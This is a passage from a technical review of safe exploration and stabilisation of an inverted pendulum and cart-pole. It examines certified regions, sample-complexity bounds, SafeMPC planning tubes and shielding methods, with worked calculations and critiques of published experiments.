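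Gallieri and colleagues tested safe exploration separately. At each step, their program chose a torque expected to yield information while keeping the predicted next state inside the safe set. The baseline applied full torque in a random direction and switched to the safe controller only when the pole had almost reached the edge of the set, with no guarantee that it would stay inside. One safe run of 50,000 steps covered about 67% of the area that the baseline covered in 50 runs of 1,000 steps each. They did not retrain the model on these data, so it is unclear how much the smaller coverage would have affected it.

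### One trajectory with a good prior model

In *Bayesian Safe Learning and Control with Sum-of-Squares Analysis and Polynomial Kernels*, Devonport, Yin and Arcak (2020) needed far less data on a simulated pendulum with the 30-degree torque limit. They gave the learner an accurate linearised model and used a Gaussian process for the rest of the acceleration. The Gaussian process's functions were polynomials of degree three, which let them compute a controller and a certified region with sum-of-squares programming.

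Before collecting any data, the program certified that a pole starting at rest could return from up to 4.5 degrees. It then recorded one trajectory that began at rest at 3 degrees. Devonport and colleagues used an exploration policy that always chooses the input to steer towards states where the model is uncertain, provided the Lyapunov function does not increase under any model error the policy allows for. The pole still returns, but it takes longer and passes through more of the certified region than under an ordinary stabilising controller, which would produce little information.

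After this single trajectory, the certified range for a resting pole grew to 16.5 degrees. In a second trajectory, starting at 14 degrees, the policy avoided the states it had already visited and briefly reversed the pole's direction on the way back.

The exploration policy clearly visited more states than the ordinary controller, but Devonport and colleagues did not compute the region that the ordinary controller's data would have given. The increase from 4.5 to 16.5 degrees therefore doesn't measure the benefit of exploration alone. The program also redesigned the controller and the Lyapunov function after the trajectory, and the accurate linear model had already fixed the gravity, friction and input coefficients near the vertical, which ruled out the false model with b = 20.

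### Why sample counts are not comparable

In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues enlarged a pendulum's certified region with 50 measurements. The safe set of Gallieri and colleagues was still growing at tens of thousands of points. Berkenkamp and colleagues had a physical model, a kernel suited to that model's errors and a program that chose each measurement, whereas Gallieri and colleagues collected their training data with random perturbations. Many points in a long recording also add little information because they are close to their neighbours. The two counts therefore don't establish how much data Gaussian processes need relative to neural networks.

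The amount of data needed also depends on the form of the model. Devonport and colleagues' polynomials in angle, speed and torque have 19 coefficients, and they assumed in their prior model that nine of these were small. A network with two layers of 64 units has thousands of weights and can represent many more kinds of motion, so it needs more data to rule out the incorrect ones.

The size of a system doesn't predict how much data is needed either. Werner and Peherstorfer stabilised a crystal model with 4,000 state variables after 16 evaluations, because their controller only had to work near the equilibrium and their program could choose the states at which the simulator evaluated the system. None of these studies makes a fair comparison of data requirements, which would use the same pole, noise and prior knowledge for every method and count every time step until each had certified the same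 region.

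## How much data does it take to stabilise a system with no working controller?

The certified methods start with a controller that already balances the pole near vertical, or a model accurate enough to compute one. A learner with neither has to find a controller while the pole is falling.

Suppose someone releases the half-metre pole at rest, 0.01 radians (0.6 degrees) from upright, with the motor off. Its unstable coordinate starts at z = 5.15 × 0.01 = 0.0515 and reaches the recovery limit of 2.57 after

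t = ln(2.57/0.0515)/3.81 = 1.03 seconds

At 50 measurements a second, the learner gets about 51 samples before the motor can no longer bring the pole back. At that point the pole leans only 16 degrees, but it is moving outward at 1.1 rad/s.

| Lean at release (rad) | Time to the limit (s) | Samples at 50 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 1.63 | 81 |

A more careful release helps very little. Each tenfold reduction in the initial lean adds only 0.6 seconds, or 30 samples.

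### A growing motion is easy to measure

Sampled 50 times a second, the unstable coordinate obeys

next z = az + bu + w

with a = 1.079, b = 0.554 and a small random disturbance w. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, analyse how quickly least squares, the standard method of fitting such equations, finds a when there is no input. If a is well below 1, the error falls like 1/√T after T samples, so halving it takes four times as much data. If a is above 1, the error falls like 1/aᵀ. For the pendulum, that halves the error every nine samples, or 0.18 seconds, which is also how long z takes to double. The disturbances stay the same size while the motion grows, so each sample shows the growth more clearly than the one before.

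The same growth also limits how long the experiment can run. Suppose the disturbances change z by about 0.005 per step. After 21 samples, z has reached a tenth of its limit, and the learner knows the growth rate to within about 10%. After 51 samples, it knows the rate to within about 1%, but the pole can no longer be recovered. These figures are for a single growing coordinate. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues covers systems with several state variables, but only those without exponential growth.

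A learner that can reset the system does not have to find a stabilising controller within a single fall. *Learning Stabilizing Controllers for Unstable Linear Quadratic Regulators from a Single Trajectory* (2020) points out that resets can limit the control cost of exploring an unstable system, whereas without resets or a known stabilising controller that cost grows exponentially. *Finite Sample Analyses for Continuous-time Linear Systems* (2025) uses resets to collect many short runs of at most ten sampling intervals each. For the pendulum at 50 samples a second, a ten-interval run lasts 0.2 seconds, and z grows from 0.05 to only 0.11. The estimation error falls like 1/√H after H runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs, which is slower than the improvement during a single long fall.

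A learner can also use resets to improve a controller without fitting a model. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) starts with a cost that discounts the future heavily, so that even a growing motion has a finite cost, and reduces the discounting as the controller improves. The falling pendulum would already count as stable with a discount factor below 0.86 per step. The number of runs required is polynomial in the system's parameters, but every run needs a reset.

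### A controller can need less data than a model

The learner has to apply some torque to find a controller, but one well-chosen torque can be enough. Suppose there is no disturbance, z is 0.1, and the learner applies −0.05 Nm, after which z is 0.080. The torque was −0.5 times z, and z shrank to 80% of its value. In a linear system, the rule u = −0.5z will then shrink z by the same factor at every step, so the learner has found a controller for z without knowing a or b.

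*On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (Werner and Peherstorfer, 2022) proves that stabilising a linear system can take less data than identifying it. Identifying a linear model with N state variables and p inputs takes at least N + p samples. If the system's motion stays within n dimensions, n suitably chosen states are enough to construct a stabilising controller, but n − 1 are never enough to guarantee a controller that stabilises every system consistent with the data. The pendulum has two state variables and one input, so identification needs at least three samples, while two suitably chosen states are enough to stabilise it.

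*Context-aware controller inference for stabilizing dynamical systems from scarce data* (2022) lowers the number further, to the number of unstable modes that the inputs or initial states can excite. For the pendulum, that is one, as in the example above. The result also holds for nonlinear systems close to the equilibrium. These are best cases because they assume exact measurements and show only that informative states exist. A learner's first few states may not be among them.

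### Systems that need exponentially many samples

For some systems, even a very large number of samples is not enough. *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* (Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues, 2022) constructs examples in which the input reaches the state that needs control only through a long chain of other states.

In a chain of three states where each link halves the signal, an input of 1 changes the third state by 0.5, the second by 0.25 one step later, and the first by 0.125 a step after that. Random disturbances of typical size 1 also act on the first state, which does not return to zero by itself. Suppose the learner does not know whether the last link pushes the first state up or down. A feedback gain that stabilises the system in one case destabilises it in the other, so the learner has to find the sign of an effect eight times smaller than the noise. This takes on the order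 of 8² = 64 samples. Each further link halves the effect and quadruples the number of samples needed.

The length of the chain corresponds to the controllability index κ, the smallest number of steps in which inputs can steer the system to any state. Let every link have a strength of at least μ, with μ below 1, and let σ² be the limit on the mean square input. Tsiamis and colleagues prove that an algorithm can stabilise every such system with probability at least 1 − δ only if the number of samples N satisfies

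Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

They also prove that the number never has to grow faster than exponentially in κ if the links are no weaker than μ and the system's coefficients are bounded. Systems with many states but a short chain are therefore not hard in this sense.

The theorem concerns systems that don't grow exponentially by themselves, which excludes the upright pendulum. A larger class that also included growing systems would be at least as hard, so this limitation matters less than the fact that disturbances in the hard examples act only on the first state. Disturbances to every state would reveal more about the links, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether systems with such disturbances could still need exponentially many samples.

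Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, showed that they can. In a two-state version of their example, the first state triples at every step, and the input affects it through the second:

next x₁ = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + βu
next x₂ = 0.5u

The coefficient β is a small direct effect of the input on the first state. If β is zero, the controller u = −36x₁ − 6x₂ brings both states to zero in two steps. Its gains are large because the input acts weakly and late on the first state, which triples in the meantime. Large gains also magnify any direct effect. With β = 0.03, the controller multiplies one combination of the states by −36 × 0.03 = −1.08 at each step, and the system diverges. Smaller gains can stabilise systems with a larger β, but no fixed gains stabilise both the system with β = 0 and one with β of 0.25 or more.

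With n states, this threshold falls to 0.5ⁿ. Measuring β to any *given* accuracy remains easy, but the accuracy the controller needs becomes exponentially finer as the chain gets longer. For a growth factor r and links of strength v below (r − 1)/2, Zeng and colleagues prove that stabilising every system in such a class takes at least

N ≥ (σ_w²/2σ²) ((r − 1)/(2v))^(2n) ln(1/(3δ))

samples, where σ_w² is the variance of the disturbances. They also ran simulations in which β was the only unknown coefficient, which makes identification trivial. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate still grew exponentially with the number of states.

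The table shows the results of both formulas when the inputs are as strong as the disturbances and the success rate is 95%. In the 2022 chain, the links have strength 0.5 and κ = n. In the 2023 chain, r = 3 and v = 0.5.

| States | Minimum samples, 2022 chain | Minimum samples, 2023 chain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 243 | 972 |
| 10 | about 250,000 | about 1 million |
| 20 | about 260 billion | about 1 trillion |

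Part of the 2023 result covers only controllers that compute the input from the present state alone. *Benefits of Linear Dynamic State Feedback in Co-stabilization* (Zeng, Ozay and Sznaier, 2026) proves that a linear controller with memory can stabilise both systems in the 2023 pair. This removes the reason that pair was hard, but it doesn't prove that learning becomes easy for the whole class, and it doesn't establish how much memory the controller needs. For the 2022 type of pair, where the sign of a link is unknown, no linear controller stabilises both versions, with or without memory.

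### A cost that grows before learning is complete

The lower bounds so far count samples. Chen and Hazan (2020), in *Black-Box Control for Linear Dynamical Systems*, instead ask how far the state must grow during a single run without resets. Their example has no disturbances and no chain, and the input acts directly on every state:

next x = Ax + u

If A were known, the input u = −Ax would bring the state to zero in one step. But A is a large matrix of random numbers, and the first step shows the learner its effect in only one direction. The new state points partly in an untested direction, where the learner can't predict A's effect and so can't cancel it. This unpredictable part grows at each step and again points partly in a new direction.

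Chen and Hazan show that when the number of state variables, d, is large, the squared size of the state very probably at least doubles at each of the first d/8 steps. With 400 state variables, it reaches at least 2⁴⁹ within 50 steps. For some systems, any learning algorithm therefore has a start-up cost that is exponential in d.

Chen and Hazan also give an algorithm whose cost nearly matches this bound, but it identifies the system by applying enormous inputs. Even with the most favourable constants their proof allows, the first test input for a system with two states would be more than 10²⁰ times the largest disturbance. A motor with a torque limit could not run the algorithm. They leave open whether inputs of moderate size could achieve the same guarantee.

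### Learning only the part that grows

Systems with more structure may be learned faster than a worst-case bound implies. Many large systems have thousands of state variables but only a few unstable modes. The rest of the motion dies out by itself, so a controller doesn't need to know much about it. Hu, Wierman and Qu (2022), in *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory*, use this in a four-stage algorithm. On the pendulum, it would work roughly as follows.

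1. **Find the growing direction.** The pole falls with the motor off. After 0.3 seconds, the shrinking part of the motion is only 5% as large as the growing part, so the state lies almost on the line θ' = 3.81θ.
2. **Measure the growth.** The program compares successive states along this line and finds that they grow by a factor of 1.079 per step.
3. **Measure the effect of the input.** The motor applies a torque proportional to the current deviation, and the program records how far this moves the state along the line a few steps later.
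4. **Compute the controller.** The program chooses the gain that cancels the growth.

For a system with n states and k unstable modes, this takes on the order of k log n steps. The state grows by a factor exponential in k, up to logarithmic terms, rather than in n. The difference is enormous for a system with 1,000 states and two unstable modes, but very small for the pendulum, which has two states and one unstable mode.

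The guarantee assumes no disturbances and, in its main version, as many inputs as unstable modes. It also requires the stable modes to decay fast enough relative to the growth of the unstable ones. For the pendulum, this means the growth rate must be below the decay rate, and the condition holds because the growth rate is 3.81 and the decay rate is 5.15. Without friction, the two rates would be equal and the condition would just fail.

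The controller may also have to act only every τ steps, so that the shrinking part can fade between corrections. This does no harm in a linear system with unlimited inputs, but it makes recovery harder when the motor is weak. If the pendulum's motor acted only every five steps, the recovery limit would drop from 2.57 to about 0.60.

*Learning to Stabilize Unknown LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2024) extends the method to systems with bounded disturbances and fewer inputs than unstable modes. Before testing an input, the algorithm waits until the state is large compared with the disturbances. This makes the measurement accurate, but a pendulum moves closer to its recovery limit during the wait. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) covers systems whose sensors don't measure the full state, such as a pendulum with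 only an angle sensor. Its method uses repeated runs that all start from zero, and the number of samples again depends on the number of unstable modes. The stable part of the system must not respond too strongly to the input, because the controller treats the stable part as an unknown disturbance.

*Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) reports a similar reduction in the number of samples for methods that improve a controller directly. With d states, m inputs and ℓ unstable modes, these methods need on the order of ℓ²m + d samples instead of d²m, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is about 1,000 instead of a million for a system with 1,000 states, one input and two unstable modes, but 3 instead of 4 for the pendulum. The method also needs data from the adjoint system, a kind of mirror image of the original dynamics, and this data is much easier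 to get from a simulator than from a machine.

### Two states and one unstable mode

None of the hard constructions describes the pendulum well. Its controllability index is 2, because torque changes the speed and speed changes the angle. The learner already knows the sign of the link from speed to angle, since speed is by definition the rate of change of the angle. Physics also fixes the torque's direct effect on the angle during one short step at about half the step length times the change in speed. Chen and Hazan's random matrix construction needs many untested directions, but the pendulum has only two.

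The learner doesn't even need an accurate estimate of the motor's strength. In the linear model at 50 samples a second, u = −Kz shrinks z for any K between 0.14 and 3.75. The ratio between these limits is

(a + 1)/(a − 1) = 2.079/0.079 = 26

so one fixed gain can stabilise two pendulums whose motors differ in strength by a factor of up to 26. The 2026 paper by Zeng and colleagues uses the same ratio as the threshold beyond which no memoryless controller works for both systems. If the motor might be connected backwards, however, no linear controller works for both possibilities, so the learner has to find the sign of b.

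The learner can find the motor's direction and approximate strength from one test torque. Full torque for a single step changes z by 0.554 × 0.368 = 0.20, about 40 times the assumed disturbance of 0.005. If the pole starts at z = 0.05 and the torque happens to push it outward, z rises to 0.26. The learner then has another 0.6 seconds, or 30 samples, before the pole can no longer be recovered.

This calculation assumes the learner can compute z, but a rough formula is enough. With K = 0.5, replacing the coefficient 5.15 in z = 5.15θ + θ' with any value from 1.5 to 20 leaves the linear model stable, although a poor value reduces the set of states from which the controller can recover.

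Larger disturbances make the test harder. Peregudin and Dinh (2026), in *Exact Noise Limits for Bounded Scalar Stabilization Experiments*, calculate how strong they can be before no experiment with limited inputs can establish a working controller. For a system with one growing coordinate and a maximum input ū, the limit on their root-mean-square size is

bū/(1 + a)

For the pendulum, this is 0.20/2.08 = 0.098 per step, about 20 times the assumed disturbance. The formula holds even if an opponent chooses the disturbances to mislead the learner. It is still optimistic for a real pole, because it allows z to pass 2.57 during the experiment and puts no limit on the torque of the final controller. It also assumes the designer knows the system when choosing the test inputs, so a learner may do worse.

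Learning with little data does not require a linear model. *Universal Stabilization with Six Records* (2026) describes a controller for a system with one state variable, an unknown nonlinear function and disturbances of unknown size. The controller stores at most six past observations and five other numbers at any time. This limits its memory rather than the total number of observations it makes, and the theory places no limit on the input.

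These theorems are of little use for judging safety, mainly because they assume no input limit. In a linear system with unlimited inputs, the state can grow a millionfold and a controller found late will still bring it back. The released pendulum's state can grow only 50-fold before the motor can no longer recover it. How long this takes depends on the growth rate, not on the number of states. Ignoring friction, a 5-centimetre pole whose motor can also hold it at 30 degrees reaches its limit after 0.28 seconds, or 14 samples, compared with 44 samples for the half-metre pole. Both have two states and one unstable mode, so a sample count based only on dimensions would be the same for both.

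An initial controller is therefore a mild assumption for the pendulum. A rough model is enough to design a controller that works near the vertical, and at the disturbance level assumed here, a few samples would be enough to find one without a model. Certifying a larger region around the vertical still requires better data.

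## Can a planned way back make it safe to leave the certified region?

A learner can safely take measurements outside its certified region if it has first planned a way back that allows for errors in its model. Suppose the example pendulum's certified region ends at z = 0.62, like the starting region in the 2016 experiment. A pole at z = 1.2 is well outside, but full inward torque brings it back to 0.62 in less than a tenth of a second.

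*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeMPC. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short sequence of inputs at every time step, applies the first one, and plans again from the new state. Ordinary MPC can fail near an unstable equilibrium because the pole may be past recovery by step 21, which a 20-step plan doesn't cover. SafeMPC therefore accepts a plan only if it ends in a region where a backup controller is known to work.

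### Always keeping one valid plan

The learner can't predict exactly where a plan will take the pole, because its model has errors. It computes a tube instead, a sequence of sets R₀, R₁, …, R_T. The first contains only the present state, and each later set contains every state the pole could be in at that step if the model's error bounds are correct. The learner may act on a plan of T steps if

- the torques stay within the motor's limit for every state in the tube,
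- the tube respects any limits on angle and speed, and
- the whole of R_T lies inside the backup region.

Suppose the learner has such a plan and applies its first input. The pole is now somewhere in R₁, and the learner looks for a new plan from there. If it finds one, it uses that plan. Otherwise it follows the remaining T − 1 steps of the old plan, which lead from any state in R₁ to the backup region, and then switches to the backup controller. It keeps looking for a new plan at every step. The pole starts inside the backup region, where the backup controller is itself a valid plan, so by induction the learner always has a way back.

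This argument holds even if no new plan exists at some steps, and Koller and colleagues could not guarantee that one always would. It also holds if a plan exists but the optimiser misses it. The learner then returns earlier than necessary and loses some data, but the pole stays up. If the error bounds are correct, the proof guarantees safety for the entire run, however long, with probability at least 1 − δ.

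### How fast the tube widens

Let r be the half-width of the tube in the unstable coordinate z. In steps of a hundredth of a second, the pendulum obeys next z = az + bu, with a = 1.039 and b = 0.272. If the plan fixes all torques in advance and the model's prediction can be wrong by ε at each step, the half-width follows

next r = ar + ε

The first error grows by a factor of a at every later step, the second error has one step less to grow, and so on. The sum after N steps is

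r = ε(aᴺ − 1)/(a − 1)

The plan can also include feedback, so that the motor applies the planned torque minus K times the difference between the actual and planned z. This changes the growth factor from a to a − bK. With K = 0.5 the factor is 0.903, so old errors shrink and the half-width never exceeds about 10ε.

The next table uses ε = 0.01 and a backup region that ends at z = 0.62. The last two columns give the largest z from which a plan of that length is certain to return the pole.

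| Steps in plan | Half-width, no feedback | Half-width, K = 0.5 | Largest z, no feedback | Largest z, K = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| 50 | 1.47 | 0.10 | no plan | 2.06 |
| 100 | 11.4 | 0.10 | no plan | 2.28 |

Without feedback, every plan longer than 32 steps fails because the tube at its end is wider than the region it has to fit into. Feedback doesn't extend the learner's reach for plans up to that length. It narrows the tube, but the plan has to reserve up to 0.05 Nm of torque for corrections, and in this example the two effects cancel exactly. Feedback helps in longer plans, where the reach approaches 2.32. Beyond that value, full torque can't overcome the instability and the worst model error together.

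Better data allow longer plans. Without feedback, reducing the error bound ε from 0.02 to 0.005 increases the longest possible plan from 20 steps to 46 and the reach from 1.39 to 2.13. The certified set in the earlier table could not grow when ε was 0.02, so planned returns let a learner with that error bound measure states it otherwise could not. Part of this advantage comes from the method of calculation, since the tube follows the error in z exactly and the earlier check used coarse safety margins.

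The full recursion in SafeMPC works with ellipses in the plane of angle and speed. The program moves and stretches the present ellipse according to the linearised model with feedback, then adds a second ellipse large enough to cover the errors. For each component of the state, that second ellipse covers an error of

βσ + ½L_h w² + L_g w

Here βσ is the Gaussian process's error bound at the centre of the tube, and w is the largest distance from the centre to any state-torque pair in the tube. L_h is an upper bound on how fast the slope of the engineer's model changes, and L_g is an upper bound on how fast the unknown model error changes.

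The last term can undo the benefit of feedback, because it grows with the width of the tube. If L_g is 0.1 in the example, the term adds 0.1 × √(1 + K²) = 0.11 to the growth factor, which rises from 0.903 to about 1.01, so the tube widens at every step. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a second recursion that also follows the slope of the Gaussian process's prediction. This recursion can give narrower tubes, and it uses the Lipschitz constants of known functions, so the engineer doesn't have to guess L_g.

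### SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum

The 2018 experiment used a pendulum with the same mass and length as the worked example but twice the friction. The prior model was linear, with too little mass and no friction. Koller and colleagues first collected 25 samples inside the backup region. They set β to 2, the same shortcut that sometimes made the bounds too narrow in the SafeOpt tests.

In the first experiment, the program could place the pole in any state before each measurement. It chose the state and torque for which the model's prediction was most uncertain, but considered only pairs from which a plan could return the pole to the backup region. It did this 300 times for each horizon T from one to five steps. Koller and colleagues compared the horizons by calculating how much information the samples gave about the unknown model error.

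With a horizon of one step, the pole had to be back inside the backup region after a single step, so the samples clustered around that region and the information gained soon levelled off. A horizon of four steps let the program sample a much larger area and gave the best result. With five steps, exploration began slowly because the tube at the end of the plan was at first too wide to fit into the region except from nearby states. Once the program had some data, the longer horizons quickly overtook the shorter ones. Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon when the information gained at the current one levels off.

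In the second experiment, the program started in the backup region and ran for 200 steps without resets, so it had to steer the pole to each informative state while always keeping a way back. A horizon of four steps again worked best, and five did slightly worse. The 2019 paper reports that horizons of three and four had performed about equally well after 50 steps, but four was clearly ahead by the end.

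Koller and colleagues also tried planning two paths at once that had to share their first torque. One was the safe return. The other was planned five steps ahead to reach informative states, using a simpler prediction without guaranteed bounds. This gathered more information at every horizon except one step. A return plan alone has to be short and cautious, so it is a poor guide to where the useful data are.

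It is unclear how close the pole came to a point of no return. Both papers give the torque limit as 1 without a unit, and describe the pole as falling beyond a certain angle because of this limit. But gravity exerts a torque of at most mgl = 0.74 Nm on this pole, so a 1 Nm motor could hold it at any angle. The limit is probably in scaled units, and the papers don't give the angle beyond which the motor can't bring the pole back upright from rest. They also don't give the length of a time step, so four steps can't be converted to seconds. The comparison between horizons is still useful, but a horizon of four steps is not a recommended setting for another pendulum.

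### What happens without a return plan

The 2019 paper also tests what the return plan contributes. A simulated cart had to carry an upright pole from position −2 to 2.6, on a rail that ended at 3.0, without letting the pole hit the floor. The learner started with no measurements and had eight attempts of 50 steps each. Koller and colleagues repeated the experiment six times, for a total of 48 attempts per setting.

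SafeMPC, with a two-step return plan, was compared to a controller that looked ahead without one and kept the predicted probability of breaking a limit low. The cost measures the distance from the goal during the last attempt, averaged over the successful runs.

| Steps looked ahead for the task | Failures without return plan | Failures with return plan | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
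| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

According to Koller and colleagues, the controller without a return plan failed for two reasons. When it planned only five steps ahead, it did not account for the later effects of its actions. It failed more often with 15 steps than with ten because the optimiser often found no acceptable plan at 15 steps, and the controller had no old plan to fall back on.

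In the last row, the return plan raised the cost by only 7%, but with shorter lookahead the cart barely made progress. Having no failures in 48 attempts is strong evidence of an improvement over the 42 failures in the first row, but weaker evidence that the failure rate is very low. A method that fails 6% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 48 independent attempts without a failure.

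### Testing one action at a time

SafeMPC has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Shielding avoids this by fixing the way back in advance. A learned policy proposes an action, and a program allows it only if a trusted backup controller could recover afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) tests this by simulating the proposed action for one step and then the backup controller for up to N steps. If the simulated system breaks no limits and reaches a region where the backup controller is safe indefinitely, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The safety proof is the same induction as for SafeMPC.

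A pendulum at 10 degrees, moving outward at 1 rad/s, has z = 1.90. The learned policy proposes full torque outward, which would take z to 2.07. The backup controller u = −0.5z can return the pole from there, taking 36 steps to bring z below 0.62, so a test with N = 40 allows the action and a test with N = 20 rejects it.

The shorter test is too strict, but it is safe. In the earlier example, a program that looked 0.2 seconds ahead and checked only for violations would have allowed an experiment from which the pole was certain to fall. If the simulation must also end in the backup region, a short horizon reduces the data the learner can collect but doesn't let the pole fall. For the same reason, Bastani can let the program reject an action when the simulation takes too long.

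For a car, the backup can be as simple as braking. A stationary car stays where it is, so a plan can end anywhere the car can safely stop. An upright pole at rest is also formally in equilibrium, and in a perfect simulation it would stay up forever with the motor off. But a real pole released 0.01 radians from upright is beyond recovery after about a second, as the last section showed. Bastani therefore requires a backup controller that actively stabilises the system at an unstable equilibrium, and a verified region around that equilibrium. He uses a linear-quadratic regulator to stabilise the system and a second policy, which can come from reinforcement learning, to bring it into the region from further out.

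The method assumes known dynamics without random disturbances. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) keeps the known dynamics but adds disturbances with a known distribution. One simulation of the recovery is then not enough, because the wind or friction could differ the next time. Its algorithm simulates the recovery many times and fits a box around the simulated states at each step. It accepts an action only if the planned recovery stays inside the safe set and ends inside the backup region, both with margins based on the size of these boxes.

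Such sampling takes a lot of computation when failures have to be rare. To show with 99% confidence that a recovery fails at most once in 10,000 times, the program must simulate about 46,000 recoveries without a failure before every action, according to a standard formula.

### Training a better backup controller

A shield can reject safe actions because its backup controller is poor. The controller u = −1.5θ from the first section can't recover a pole that swings through the upright position at 2.4 rad/s, so a shield based on it would keep the learner away from that state even with a perfect model.

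Rabiee and Safari (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, improve the backup controller during learning. They start with several controllers, each able to keep the system inside a small backup region. From a given state, the program simulates each controller for a fixed time and computes a score h, which is the lower of the smallest safety margin along the simulated path and the margin inside the backup region at the end. The state is safe if at least one controller has a positive score.

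The program then treats h as a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe set. It picks the torque closest to the one the learned policy wants, subject to

h' ≥ −α(h − ε)

where h' is the rate of change of h, α is a positive constant and ε is a small margin. The worked pendulum shows the effect, if one takes h = 2.57 − z for positive z, α = 10 and no margin. At z = 1 the policy may use any torque. At z = 2 the motor has to push inward with at least 0.07 Nm, so z may still grow, but slowly. At z = 2.5 the required torque is 0.33 Nm. A shield that simply switches would leave the policy alone until the last moment and then override it completely.

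One of the backup controllers is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to increase h. An untrained network can't endanger the system. The program takes the best score among all the controllers, so a useless network adds no states to the safe set, and inside the original regions control switches from the network to the original controllers.

In the pendulum test, Rabiee and Safari used one backup region around the upright position and one around 90 degrees. The learner had to hold the pole at 0.8 radians (46 degrees), outside the initial safe set. After 100 episodes, the network had enlarged the set enough to include this angle. Training caused no safety violations, and the learner earned a higher reward than with the two fixed controllers alone. A learner without a filter repeatedly broke the limits.

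The program had the exact equations, so this growth did not come from data about the dynamics. It shows that the backup controller can keep a safe set small even when the model is perfect. The test was also easy, because the motor could exert 1.5 times the largest torque from gravity, enough to hold the pole at any angle, and "safe" meant staying within 151 degrees of upright and below a speed limit. Anyone repeating the test should check the printed formula for the second backup controller. It gives zero torque at 90 degrees, where gravity would pull the pole down, so it probably leaves out a constant holding torque.

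### A shield with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) drops the assumption of known dynamics and uses a Gaussian process to learn them from the system's own trials. Before each action, the program predicts the recovery under the backup controller as a sequence of ellipsoids, and checks that they stay inside the limits and end in the backup region. It computes the ellipsoids with formulas instead of samples, so a lower risk limit doesn't make the check slower.

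The guarantee adds up the risk of each step. If each recovery has at most a 0.0001 probability of failing, the chance of a failure in 200 steps is at most 2%, which gives the 98% lower bound on the probability of no failure in the cart-pole results. SafeMPC's guarantee doesn't weaken with time, but it needs error bounds that hold everywhere at once.

On the cart-pole, where the pole had to stay within 12 degrees of upright, the trained learner reached the maximum score of 200 in all five runs without a violation. A second task rewarded the learner for moving the cart at a target speed. The table compares the new shield with two shields that use the exact dynamics and with two common learning methods that limit only the average number of violations.

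| Method | Average score on the second task | Share of safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shield with learned model | 31 | 100% |
| Bastani's shield, exact model | 43 | 100% |
| Later version of that shield, exact model | 65 | 100% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 152 | 98% |
| PPO with a penalty for violations | 171 | 81% |

The scores of the three shields vary too much between runs to rank them with confidence. But all three scored less than half as much as the methods that sometimes let the pole fall, so requiring a way back greatly lowered scores on this task.

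These safety figures describe the end of training. Early on, the system broke its limits because the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data for accurate error bounds. Goodall and Belardinelli call these violations temporary, but for a learner on a real machine they matter most. The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated from the start, whereas in these experiments it became calibrated only with data that the learner collected partly by breaking the limits.

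The bound of 98% is also too optimistic. The program sizes each ellipsoid at 3.82 standard deviations, which contains 99.99% of the outcomes for a single variable. The cart-pole has four variables, and if they are normally distributed, an ellipsoid of that size leaves out about 0.6% of the outcomes. Containing 99.99% would take 4.85 standard deviations. The pole doesn't necessarily fall when the state leaves an ellipsoid, since the ellipsoid may lie well inside the limits, but the proof assumes that the probability of leaving is only 0.01%.

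The check is also slow. Goodall and Belardinelli report a computing time of 1.65 seconds for a recovery of 20 steps and a model with 1,000 data points. With the motor off, the pendulum in the worked example at z = 1.90 is beyond recovery after 0.08 seconds, so a real pole would need a check at least 20 times faster, or a backup controller that runs during the computation.

In one simulation, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. The robot has 11 measured variables, and Goodall and Belardinelli could verify only a tiny region around its standing position. From almost every state, the shield found no certain way back into this region and handed control to the backup controller. This happened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot received a perfect safety score, but it stood still for 1,000 steps instead of hopping forward.

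### When the way back exists only in the model

All of these methods need a backup region before learning starts, and the experiments used the true dynamics to provide one. In SafeMPC's pendulum test, Koller and colleagues used a cautious approximation of the true region of attraction, which they could compute because they had the true equations. For the cart-pole, they designed the backup controller from the true system, linearised. Goodall and Belardinelli also gave the learner a region computed from the equations of motion. A learner that doesn't know its dynamics has to get the region some other way, for example from the Lyapunov method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, and then it depends on that method's assumptions too.

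The tube is only as reliable as the model behind it, and Koller and colleagues write that their safety constraints are "as reliable as our statistical model". In the earlier example, the pole is at 10 degrees, moving outward at 2 rad/s, and cannot be recovered. A learner that uses the prior model from the 2016 experiment nevertheless calculates that 0.36 seconds of full torque will bring the unstable coordinate back to the edge of the starting region. If its error bounds are too narrow to include the true mass, the whole tube ends inside the backup region and the learner accepts the plan. When the plan ends, the real pole leans more than 30 degrees and is still falling.

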